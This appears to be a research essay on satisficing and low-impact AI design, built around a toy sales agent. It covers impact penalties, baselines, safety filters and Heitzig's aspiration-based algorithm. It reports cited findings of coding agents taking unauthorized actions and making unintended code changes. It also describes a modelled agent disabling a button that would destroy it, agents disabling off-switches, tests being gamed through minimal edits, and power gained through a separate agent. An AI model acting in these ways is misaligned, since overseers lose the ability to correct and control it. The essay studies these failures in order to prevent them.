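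In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that picks a random move can fare much worse than one that picks a random goal. The player starts with five possible moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. An agent that picks its first move at random survives a fifth of the time. Another agent picks at random one of the screens it could be seeing after 1,000 steps, then plans how to reach it. If nearly all of those screens can be seen only by an agent that is still alive, it will nearly always climb down the ladder.

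In the sales example, the random satisficer draws an outcome. An agent that acted randomly might instead flip a fair coin for each of 12 sales, adding one unit of pressure for heads and one of discount for tails. Once either quantity reached 10, it would add all remaining units to the other. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of twelve flips, 924 lead to (6, 6), and only 158 take either quantity to 10. This agent takes a borderline act less than 4% of the time, compared with 44% for the agent that draws from the triangle.

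Random steps are safer here only because the coin is fair and the middle of the triangle's sloping side is far from both limits. If each sale had a three-in-four chance of coming from pressure, the agent would take a borderline act 39% of the time.

### Do the counts predict anything?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that counting arguments show much about how an agent will behave. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mainly criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and others about optimal agents, but he expects many of his points to apply to its successors.

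In one of Thorstad's examples, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we swapped those values, he would rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of rearranging the values would favour a crime. But he was never likely to have the rearranged values, and adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because an agent acts on the values it has.

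In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad makes a related complaint about designers. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about how designers choose an agent's goals shows at most that they should use some judgement. Choosing well may be hard, but that needs a separate argument.

These are good objections to inferring an agent's likely goals from a count of possible goals. They apply much less to a satisficer that picks uniformly from its satisfactory options, because the number of options of each kind determines how often it picks that kind. If Thorstad chose at random, with equal odds, among helping, robbing, blackmail and murder, he would commit a crime three times in four. The sales agent's 43.75% also describes how it will behave, with its target and values held fixed.

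Another of Thorstad's arguments does pose a problem for the random satisficer. He imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so counting states implies that most goals would now lead agents there. Either this is right and designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same and counting states was a poor guide from the start.

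The same question arises whenever an agent draws "uniformly", since someone has to decide what counts as one option. The sales agent could first draw a sales total between 12 and 20, with every total equally likely, and then draw a permitted split between pressure and discount. This method also seems even-handed, but it selects acts in the narrow corner near (10, 10) much more often, and the chance of a borderline act rises from 44% to about 60%. Neither method is the correct one, and an agent's designers might not notice that they had chosen between them.

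### How rare are the dangerous acts?

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) treats random choice as a useful safety measure in itself, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Heitzig, who co-wrote the paper, has also worried that unsafe ways of reaching a goal might be too common for a uniform draw to avoid. He would rather use the agent's freedom to favour safer acts, and the paper suggests weighting the draw by safety criteria.

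The two views are compatible, and the disagreement is about how many of the satisfactory acts are dangerous. The claim about special acts is right about (10, 10), since a maximizer always chooses that point and a random draw has essentially no chance of selecting it. Something similar is true of the heroin plan in Arbital's example if there are thousands of other ways to make people happy enough.

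But borderline acts can be ordinary and common. In the triangle, they fill two wide strips that cover nearly half the area. On Mary's bridge, a random draw would kill Bob half the time. A higher target can also make dangerous acts common by eliminating the safe ones. If the sales agent must sell 16, three-quarters of its satisfactory acts are borderline.

Choosing at random removes the agent's reason to go to a limit without giving it a reason to stay away. How often the agent ends up near a limit depends on how many of the good-enough acts lie near one and how likely it is to pick them.

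## Staying as close as possible to a default

An agent can stay close to a *default* instead of choosing at random. The default is what the agent would do if nobody had set a target, or what a trusted model of ordinary behaviour would do in its place. If the default is good enough, the agent keeps to it. Otherwise, it takes the satisfactory act that differs least from the default.

Suppose that, without a target, the sales agent would set both pressure and discount at 2 and make 4 sales. It needs 8 more to reach its target of 12. If we measure departures from the default by straight-line distance on the graph, one large change counts for more than two changes of half the size, so the agent splits the increase equally and ends up at (6, 6). That leaves a margin of 4, the largest possible with 12 sales, even though the rule doesn't use the limits.

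Other defaults work out less well:

| Default | Margin of the default | Sales short of 12 | Nearest satisfactory act | Margin of that act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 8 | (6, 6) | 4 |
| (5, 1) | 5 | 6 | (8, 4) | 2 |
| (8, 3) | 2 | 1 | (8.5, 3.5) | 1.5 |
| (8, 0) | 2 | 4 | (10, 2) | 0 |
| (9, 5) | 1 | 0 | (9, 5) | 1 |

If *m* is the larger of the two default settings and *s* is the shortfall in sales, the agent adds *s*/2 to each setting, so

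margin left = 10 − *m* − *s*/2.

If the result is negative, the agent reaches one limit, makes up the remaining sales with the other setting, and has a margin of 0. The defaults (8, 3) and (8, 0) both start with a margin of 2, but (8, 0) loses all of it because it is further from the target.

For a default that falls short of 12 sales, the formula simplifies to 4 minus half the difference between the two settings. The defaults (0, 0), (2, 2) and (5, 5) therefore all lead to (6, 6), and the act is borderline only if the settings differ by more than 6. The agent keeps a default that already meets the target, such as (9, 5). If the company's salespeople habitually work just inside the rules, an agent that takes their habits as its default will do the same.

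### What counts as a small change

These results depend on how we measure distance. Suppose we add up the changes in pressure and discount instead. From (8, 0), the acts (8, 4), (10, 2) and everything between them now tie, since each involves a total change of 4, so the agent's margin could be anything from 0 to 2. From (2, 2), every act on the sloping side of the triangle ties, so the agent needs another rule to choose among them.

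Giving pressure more weight only partly helps. If the square of a change in pressure counts three times as much as the square of a change in discount, the agent goes from (8, 0) to (9, 3), which has a margin of 1. But from (2, 2) the agent goes to (4, 8), and its margin falls from 4 to 2, because the weighting pushes it towards the discount limit.

A bad measure can favour what a prohibition is meant to prevent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste, and another produces more waste, all of it harmless. The system prefers the toxic reaction because its waste weighs less.

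The obvious default for coding agents is to leave the code as it is, and they would do better to stay closer to it. According to *SNARE* (2026), agents did something unauthorized as well as the task in response to about one in five harmless requests, and benchmarks that check only whether the task is complete count such runs as successes. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases.

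A rule of making the smallest edit that passes the tests would discourage much of this, but it could also encourage cheating. A proper fix might take forty lines, while a special case for the failing input takes one line and changing the expected answer in the test might take a single character.

### Armstrong's limited satisficer

Stuart Armstrong, who argued in 2011 that satisficers want to become maximizers, later tried to define the unobtrusive agent that people often mean by a satisficer. In his post *Defining a limited satisficer*, he suggests that such an agent would be of little help to a maximizer with the same goal and would put up little effective resistance to an agent trying to thwart that goal. Knowing that the satisficer exists would also reveal little about the future.

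A commenter offered a more compact version. Let *u*(*x*) be how good a solution *x* is, and let *n*(*x*) be the effort it takes plus the harm it does to others. A well-behaved satisficer minimizes *n*(*x*) among solutions for which *u*(*x*) exceeds a threshold. If its task is to keep a room at the right brightness, it adjusts the curtains before it considers launching a satellite to block the sun.

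This is the sales agent's rule, with *n* as the distance from the default. Another commenter pointed out that people tend to assume that disrupting the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone takes hardly more effort than just making ten paperclips, an agent that saves effort may do either. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he wanted to penalize the disruption directly.

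*Creating a satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes a way to keep an agent close to a default without listing everything it should leave alone. One agent designs the satisficer, and a second can veto the design. The designer wants the satisficer's goal *u* to do well and some other quantity *v* to be low. The second agent wants *v* to be high and cares very slightly about *u*. The designer would not want a satisficer that raised *v*, and the second agent would veto one that lowered it. Since the designer doesn't know what *v* is, it has to produce a satisficer that leaves almost every possible *v* alone.

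Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, doubted that this would protect what people care about. She argued that if no candidate for *v* resembled human values, the satisficer could destroy those values without affecting any *v*. Armstrong replied that the satisficer would have to kill or disable people to do that, and that almost any *v* would then be easier to pursue because fewer people would stand in the way.

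Taylor then suggested a way around this reply. The design could give control of the world to an agent with a randomly chosen goal, adjusting the odds so that the expected value of almost every *v* stayed the same. That agent would very probably have no interest in human values.

The sales agent can exploit averages in the same way. If it tosses a coin to choose between (10, 2) and (2, 10), its average settings are (6, 6). A measure based only on averages can't distinguish this gamble from (6, 6), but the agent has a margin of 0 whichever way the coin lands. To rule this out, the measure has to compare whole distributions or penalize each possible outcome separately.

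### Putting a price on impact

Many designs treat closeness to the default as something to trade off against success. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give their agent the utility function

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures impact and *μ* sets the price of impact. Their default is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. They suggest describing the world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and penalizing the AI if switching it on changes the probabilities of those facts.

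They also put a ceiling on *u*, and the sales example shows why this matters. Suppose the agent's score is its sales minus *μ* times its distance from (2, 2). Moving one unit along the diagonal adds about 1.41 sales, so the agent stays at (2, 2) if *μ* is above 1.41 and goes all the way to (10, 10) if *μ* is below it. No value of *μ* gives it a reason to stop at (6, 6) in particular. But if sales beyond 12 add nothing to the score, the agent stops at (6, 6) for any positive *μ* below 1.41.

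Armstrong and Levinstein warn of a similar jump in practice. A designer might start with a very high *μ* and reduce it gradually until the AI does something useful, but a single small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may even be no value of *μ* that makes the AI both useful and low-impact, as would happen if news that it had done anything would change economic policy or the future of AI research.

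### Leaving options open

Researchers then looked for measures of impact that a program could calculate. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures which states of the world an agent's actions make harder to reach. For example, someone who breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, less if getting there takes more steps, and 0 if the agent can't get there at all. If *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the *baseline*, the state that would hold by default, the penalty is

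*d*(*s*; *s*′) = the average, over all states *y*, of max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a multiple of *d*. In one test, it had to push a box out of its way on a small grid. The shorter route left the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one left it movable. A cruder penalty, based only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline state, treated both pushes as equally irreversible, so the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability, it took the longer one, because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable.

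*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. In the version by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the designer supplies several auxiliary goals. For each one, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could still do at goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

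The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gaining abilities as well as to losing them. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would improve its prospects at almost every goal, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from doing that.

Turner and his co-authors tried the method on five small grids, including one with an off-switch. The full version behaved as they wanted on all five, their version of relative reachability on three, and an agent with no penalty on two. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough in one test. They think this works because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, so protecting arbitrary goals also tends to protect the ones that matter.

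Both penalties protect the agent's own options, not its margin from what is forbidden. A salesman who bullies a customer up to the legal limit may have as many options afterwards as before, and so incur no penalty. An agent penalized for increasing its own power may also be able to build a separate agent that gains the power instead, a loophole that Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss in their review in *Low-impact agency*. The sales agent's contractor is a small-scale example.

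### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began, but the world also changes by itself. Krakovna and her co-authors put agents in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents with the starting state as their baseline took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi is irreversible, although this had nothing to do with their task.

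The *inaction* baseline compares the world with what it would be now if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. In another test, however, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so some versions of the penalty continued for as long as the vase was intact. With those versions, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

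The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. With this baseline, the agent receives a penalty once for saving the vase and has no reason to break it afterward. But sometimes offsetting is desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the stepwise penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

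The sales agent can have the same problem. Suppose its target rises from 12 to 18 for a month, so the agent moves from (6, 6) to (9, 9), and then the target returns to 12. The agent goes back to (6, 6) if its default is still (2, 2), but if its default is to leave the current settings alone, it stays at (9, 9), because that is good enough. Its margin is then 1 instead of 4, and a busier month might use that up.

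Doing nothing may also be dangerous. A driver who stops steering on a winding road will crash, and in the 2018 paper's example, an agent measured against that default would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and her co-authors wrote in 2020 that the baseline should represent "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action", since the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, which seems right for an agent that has to respect prohibitions. A rule against crashing applies even to a driver who lets go of the wheel, so an agent that stays close to that default may well break the rule.

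### SafeLife and later work

Those grids had few possible states. In 2020, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, used SafeLife, a game with billions of states, based on Conway's Game of Life. Coloured cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and the agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. It gets no reward for leaving green cells alone, so the damage it does to them measures its side effects.

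The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The baseline agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. In the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the penalized agent earned 111% of the baseline's reward with 39% of its side effects. In a task that involved removing cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the damage, and in another task it had 63% of the baseline's side effects but earned less reward. With a much stronger penalty, the agent stopped moving altogether.

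The same problem appears in newer training methods. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap" in which agents that were penalized for violations but not rewarded for results completed no tasks. A rule that puts the target first avoids this, because the sales agent may not stay at (2, 2) even if it would prefer to. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts two orderings. An earlier method puts the task first, then reduces side effects as far as a set loss of performance allows. The 2026 design first excludes acts that would harm others unacceptably, then lets the agent pursue its own objective among the remaining acts.

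Other recent work keeps the baseline but changes what counts as a departure from it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only harmful effects, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a reference action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has several weaker overseers score each act. It penalizes differences from the scores of a cautious baseline and raises the penalty after each violation. This keeps the long-run rate of violations near a chosen level, but only because a high enough penalty always brings the agent back to the baseline, so the baseline has to be safe.

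### Safety filters

Engineers who design controllers for cars and aircraft often use a *safety filter*, which also makes the smallest change it can. An ordinary controller proposes an action without taking safety into account. The filter lets the action through if it is permitted and otherwise replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

If the sales agent proposes (6, 6), a simple filter leaves it unchanged. If it proposes (13, 4), the filter changes this to (10, 4), which has a margin of 0. The permitted act nearest to a forbidden proposal always lies on the boundary. If it lay strictly inside, the filter could move it slightly closer to the proposal without breaking a rule, so it wouldn't be the nearest. A filter may therefore prevent every violation and still produce many borderline acts.

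Many filters act earlier by using a *control barrier function*, an approach that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. The function *h* is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the version that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, the filter picks the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies

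rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number. As *h* gets smaller, it may fall only more and more slowly, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one.

For the sales agent, let *h* be 10 minus the pressure *p*. Pressure may then rise by at most *α*(10 − *p*) a day. Suppose *α* is ½ and the agent, starting from 0, keeps trying to raise pressure by 3 a day. The filter does nothing until pressure reaches 4. At 8, it allows a rise of 1 a day, and at 9, a rise of ½. Pressure never reaches 10, but the margin drops below 1 in just under five days. If *α* is ¼, this takes about nine days. With a smaller *α*, the filter starts restricting the agent sooner, but given enough time, the agent can still get as close to the limit as it likes.

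*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents this adjustability as an advantage over filters that typically step in only at the boundary. The adjustability does give an imprecise system more warning. But *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the safety conditions may conflict with what the machinery can physically do, leaving the filter no available action. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies another problem, in which filtered systems come to rest in the wrong place. For example, a robot heading straight for something behind a wall might stop at the wall and stay there.

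Filters are still useful because they block forbidden proposals and let an agent that proposes (6, 6) keep its margin of 4. But a filter takes the proposal as its default, so any margin has to come from whatever made the proposal or from making the filter's limits stricter than the real ones.

### When the default keeps an agent inside

An agent that stays near its default keeps a good margin if the default is well inside the limits and meeting the target doesn't require moving too far toward them. This can work well even when there are many limits. Suppose a job sets limits on fifty quantities, but only two of them, pressure and discount, affect sales. An agent that stays as close as possible to its default changes only those two, provided it can change each quantity separately.

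The rule works much less well when the only way to reach the target is to do more of something restricted. Suppose head office fixes the discount at 2. Starting from (2, 2), the agent can no longer split the extra 8 sales between pressure and discount, so it has to raise pressure to 10, which uses up the default's entire margin of 8.

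## An agent that holds its results within a range

The sales agent's target of 12 is only a minimum, so selling 20 also meets it. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals can also have an upper limit. In the project's example, an AI system that manages the climate would keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing GDP, instead of maximizing some function of temperature and economic output. Many plans might achieve this, and the designs use the freedom to choose among them to make the agent safer.

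### What an upper limit does

Suppose the sales agent must sell between 12 and 13. This rules out (10, 10) and (8, 8) and leaves a narrow strip along the sloping side of the triangle, with an area of 7.5 instead of 32. An act drawn at random from the strip has a 26.7% chance of being borderline, down from 43.75%.

But the strip still contains (10, 2), and narrowing it hardly helps. Even if the agent must sell exactly 12, a quarter of its available acts are borderline. Lowering the range works much better. With a range of 8 to 9 sales, no acts are borderline, because the agent can't push either quantity above 9 without selling too much.

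An upper limit also removes some reasons to overshoot. When sales varied with luck, an agent that wanted the best chance of making at least 12 went to (10, 10). An agent that wants the best chance of landing between 12 and 13 will aim for about 12.5, if luck is as likely to help as to hurt. The contractor who always makes 20 sales is also no use to this agent, which weakens Armstrong's argument that a satisficer might as well become a maximizer. But this assumes that each result has to fall within the range, while SatisfIA's agents only need their average result to fall within it.

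### Passing the range from step to step

Dima and colleagues wrote an algorithm for such agents in 2024. The agent has a model that gives the probability of each consequence of each act. Its designers choose one or more quantities to track, such as sales, and a range in which the expected totals must fall.

In an invented example, the sales agent starts the week by choosing among phoning customers, visiting them and going to a trade fair. Depending on what it does later in the week, phoning can lead to 4 to 10 expected sales, visits to 10 to 15, and the fair to 15 to 20. The agent finds these *feasible* ranges by working backwards from the end of the week, calculating the most and the fewest sales it could expect at each point.

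The agent then picks one act freely, by any method its designers like. If it picks visits, its goal of 12 to 13 fits inside the feasible range, and it can go ahead. If it picks phoning, the goal doesn't fit, so the agent shifts it down to the nearest range that does, 9 to 10. To make up for this, it also picks a *counteracting* act that can bring in more, in this case the trade fair, and shifts the goal for that act up to 15 to 16. The two shifted ranges average out to 12 to 13, so the agent chooses between phoning and the trade fair with equal probability. In general, it gives the freely chosen act the highest probability that keeps the average within the goal.

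After acting, the agent sees how lucky it has been and adjusts its goal again. Suppose it chose visits, and good and bad weeks are equally likely. In a good week, it can still expect anything from 12 to 18 sales, and in a bad week, from 8 to 12. Before it knew which kind of week it would have, the middle of its goal was 12.5, halfway between the 10 and 15 sales that visits could lead to. So it now aims for the middle of its new range, which is 15 in a good week and 10 in a bad one. It keeps the same leeway of half a sale above or below, then chooses its next act the same way.

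Sometimes the goal has to shrink to fit the new situation, and designers can also shrink it on purpose. A narrower range for later steps lets the agent give its freely chosen act a higher probability now, but leaves it less freedom afterwards. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that reduces this freedom evenly. With one quantity and ten steps to go, the range loses a tenth of its original width at each step and ends as a single number. An agent that begins as a satisficer, with the top of its range at the most it could possibly achieve, can therefore acquire a real upper limit along the way.

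The algorithm also handles several quantities at once, as when an agent has to buy ten apples or oranges for at most a euro each. The possible results form a complicated many-sided shape, and the agent works with a simpler one inside it, a triangle for two quantities or a pyramid with four corners for three. Each corner is the expected result of following one policy throughout. In simulations with *d* quantities, for *d* up to 8, the agent tried fewer than 2*d* + 1 policies on average to find suitable corners. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the number grows in proportion to *d* more generally.

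### Right on average

If the agent's model is correct and the goal is feasible at the start, the expected totals will provably meet the goal. At every step, the average of the ranges the agent might pass on to the next step lies inside its current range, so the guarantee holds whatever the agent chooses and however chance events turn out.

This guarantee limits the result of any particular week very little. The agent that chose visits could have sold 12 in either kind of week, since 12 was the least it could expect in a good week and the most it could expect in a bad one. Instead it aimed for 15 in a good week and 10 in a bad one, so it planned to miss its goal of 12 to 13 either way.

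The sales agent can do something more extreme and still meet its goal. If it takes (10, 10) with probability 0.6 and (0, 0) with probability 0.4, it sells 12 on average but has a margin of 0 most of the time. It could also phone the contractor with probability 0.6 and otherwise do nothing. The project's members have themselves warned about lotteries like these. An agent told to restore the average temperature of pre-industrial times could meet that goal by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

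The algorithm allows more moderate behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. If the agent freely picks (0, 0), perhaps because doing nothing looks safe, it needs a counteracting act that sells more than 12. If that act is (9, 9), which sells 18, the agent can choose (0, 0) only a third of the time.

One reader of the project's earlier work worried that a powerful agent might try unreasonably hard to make sure it harvested exactly the right number of apples. The reply was that the agent cares only about the average over many attempts. Caring only about the average removes the reason to try so hard, but it also makes the lotteries acceptable.

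Dima and colleagues suggest preferring acts that keep the variance of the total small. The lottery between (10, 10) and (0, 0) has a standard deviation of 9.8 sales. If sales don't depend on luck, (6, 6) has a standard deviation of zero, but unfortunately so does (10, 2), so variance doesn't distinguish between them.

Designers can also have the agent track events instead of amounts. If a quantity is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of the event. Dima and colleagues point out that a goal can then require a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one. The company could require at least a 90% chance of selling between 12 and 13, and at most a 1% chance of breaking a rule. The lottery would fail the first requirement because it always sells 0 or 20.

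The agent also finds out before it acts whether its goal is feasible. If the company asked for 22 sales and no violations, the agent would find that it can't have both. If the company forgot to mention violations and the agent's model included forbidden acts, the agent would find that (11, 11) works. Agents that learn by trial and error may not get such a warning. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), which studies a different satisficing method, agents whose target was too high kept exploring and never settled.

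Capping the chance of a violation is useful, but it doesn't exclude (10, 2), because (10, 2) breaks no rule if the company's limits are correct.

### When the agent has to learn the numbers

All this relies on an accurate model. The project's first experiments, in 2023, used agents that had to learn from experience. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarizes the work, which a student did during an internship with Heitzig. In *Q-learning*, an agent estimates how much reward each act will eventually lead to and normally takes the act with the highest estimate. The student adapted this method so that the agent aimed for a set average reward instead.

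*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports promising results on a simple problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers with different payouts, but disappointing results in more complex settings. Even on the lever problem, the agent's estimates started out too low. Its target therefore appeared hard to reach, so it began each round by taking the most rewarding actions and overshot the target. Later in training, it compensated by avoiding reward towards the end of each round.

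An agent that aims for a particular amount needs accurate estimates of how much each act yields, whereas an ordinary Q-learner only has to rank its acts correctly, because it takes the best one. If the sales agent believed that each unit of pressure or discount brought in only 0.6 of a sale, it would conclude that 12 sales take 20 units and choose (10, 10), even though it was not trying to maximize.

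The student then tried learning the upper and lower estimates separately, and compared this with a cruder method that just subtracts the reward earned so far from the target. After a million training steps, the new method did as well as the cruder one on the levers and on a small boat-racing game, but it still did poorly at crossing an empty grid. Heitzig's team moved on to agents that plan with a given model, which let them study the choice of acts without these problems.

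### Two criteria for safer acts

The algorithm meets its goal no matter how the agent uses its freedom to choose acts, so designers can make the agent's choices favour safety. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for this, but offer no proof or experiment showing that the criteria make an agent safer.

Their *disordering potential* measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or set out to cause chaos. It is the entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, of what would happen if the agent tried to make events as unpredictable as possible. For a state *s*, they calculate it as

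*H*(*s*) = log Σ exp *H*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the acts *a* available in that state. *H*(*s*, *a*) adds the unpredictability of the act's immediate result to the expected disordering potential of the state it leads to. If nothing depends on luck, *H*(*s*) is simply the logarithm of the number of different sequences of acts still open to the agent.

Suppose the sales agent could ask for the password to the company's whole customer database, and that this would raise the number of sequences open to it from 100 to 10,000. Its disordering potential would rise from 4.6 to 9.2, which counts against asking. This seems a sensible precaution, similar to the impact measures that limit an agent's power. But it has little bearing on the agent's choice of pressure and discount. If the agent sets both once and the month then takes a predictable course, its disordering potential is 0 whether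 it chooses (10, 2) or (6, 6).

The other main criterion is *divergence from a default policy*, which might come from observing people do similar work. For a single decision, the penalty for an act is

log(*p*/*D*(*a*)),

where *D*(*a*) is the probability that the default would choose the act and *p* is the probability that the agent will. The agent doesn't know *p* when it calculates the penalty, so it uses a rough guess, such as one third if it tracks a single quantity. An act that salespeople choose 10% of the time then has a penalty of 1.2, and one that they choose 1% of the time has a penalty of 3.5. For longer tasks, the agent adds the penalties it expects for later decisions. This criterion favours (6, 6) over (10, 2) only if the people it learned from did.

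### Weighting acts instead of minimizing a penalty

The agent doesn't simply take the act with the lowest penalty. Dima and colleagues recommend a *softmin* rule, which gives each act a probability proportional to

exp(−*β* × penalty),

where the penalty is a weighted sum of all the criteria. At *β* = 0, every act is equally likely. As *β* grows, the agent concentrates on acts with low penalties, and in the limit it always takes the lowest. If divergence is the only criterion and just one decision remains, *β* = 1 makes the agent draw acts in the same proportions as the default. At *β* = 2, an act that the default chooses ten times as often as another becomes a hundred times as likely.

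They advise against minimizing an agent's disordering potential completely, because optimizing anything, including a safety criterion, can have unintended consequences. For example, an agent that did this might lock its customers into long contracts just because that leaves fewer possible futures.

*Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals* (Heitzig, 2024) gives an example in which minimizing a penalty backfires. An agent has a week to bring home 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day, so two a day would be enough. To keep it away from extremes, its designers might penalize it when the number of apples it still needs is far from the middle of what would remain possible. An agent that minimizes this penalty harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then does nothing for the rest of the week. If the penalty depends on the size of the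 day's harvest instead, the agent does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and has to pick six on each of the last two. Adding the two penalties together doesn't prevent a harvest of six on the first day.

So two measures meant to discourage extreme acts both take the agent to its daily limit. Heitzig thinks this happens because they look only one step ahead, and he hopes that measures that look further, such as disordering potential, will do better. But he warns that designers may still forget some aspect of safety, which would make their combined penalty another badly specified objective. The agent should keep some randomness in case that happens.

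*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives this caution some formal support. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing an imperfect stand-in for what people want, unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, though, following the stand-in can improve on the present state of affairs. The result concerns rewards, but an agent that minimizes a safety penalty is also optimizing an imperfect stand-in.

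Heitzig has since applied soft selection to a different kind of goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describe agents that favour acts that give people more power to achieve whatever goals they have. This is quite a change from SatisfIA, which aimed to do without an objective function. The reason for not maximizing fully is the same, since Heitzig and Potham think their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

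But a soft rule can't make up for every flaw in the measure. In one of their simple models, people could pause the agent or destroy it. The agent would usually let them pause it but disable the button that destroys it, because people would permanently have less power without its help. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, but a company that had forbidden its agent to tamper with the button would presumably think it was.

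### Adding the margin

None of these criteria measures how far an act is from a prohibition, but designers could add one that does. Suppose the sales agent picks at random from its satisfactory acts, weighting each by exp(*β* × margin), so that acts with a larger margin are more likely.

| Sales required | *β* | Chance of a borderline act | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 12 | 0 | 43.75% | 1.3 |
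| at least 12 | 1 | 11.8% | 2.3 |
| at least 12 | 2 | 1.4% | 3.0 |
| 12 to 13 | 0 | 26.7% | 1.9 |
| 12 to 13 | 1 | 4.1% | 2.9 |
| 12 to 13 | 2 | 0.3% | 3.3 |

The weighting makes a bigger difference than the upper limit, but the two work well together. These figures are for a goal that each act must meet separately. If the agent had to meet it only on average, it could pick (0, 0), which has the largest margin, but would then have to compensate with an act that sells too much.

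Heitzig suggests choosing *β* by deciding how much more likely the best act should be than the worst. Margins in the triangle run from 0 to 4, so at *β* = 1 the act with the largest margin is about 55 times as likely as one with no margin, and at *β* = 2 it is about 3,000 times as likely. Even at *β* = 2, an agent with no upper limit on sales that draws a new act every working day will take three or four borderline acts a year.

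Weighted sums also have the weakness that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. The agent might take (10, 2) because it does very well on disordering potential. To limit such trade-offs, Heitzig proposes filtering acts by one criterion at a time. The agent could first keep only the acts whose margin is in the top tenth of the scale from worst to best, then apply its other criteria to those. In the triangle, these are the acts with a margin of at least 3.6. They make up only 1% of the area, but the agent can still choose among them, and none is borderline.

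The right *β* also depends on how many limits there are. With fifty independent limits and no target, an agent drawing uniformly kept a margin of at least 1 only 0.5% of the time. Weighting by margin raised this to about 4% at *β* = 2 and 48% at *β* = 5. At *β* = 10, borderline acts almost disappeared and the average margin was about 5. If designers tuned *β* on two limits and then added forty-eight more, the agent's acts would nearly always be borderline, even though it gave the margin as much weight as before.

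## Choosing the act with the greatest margin

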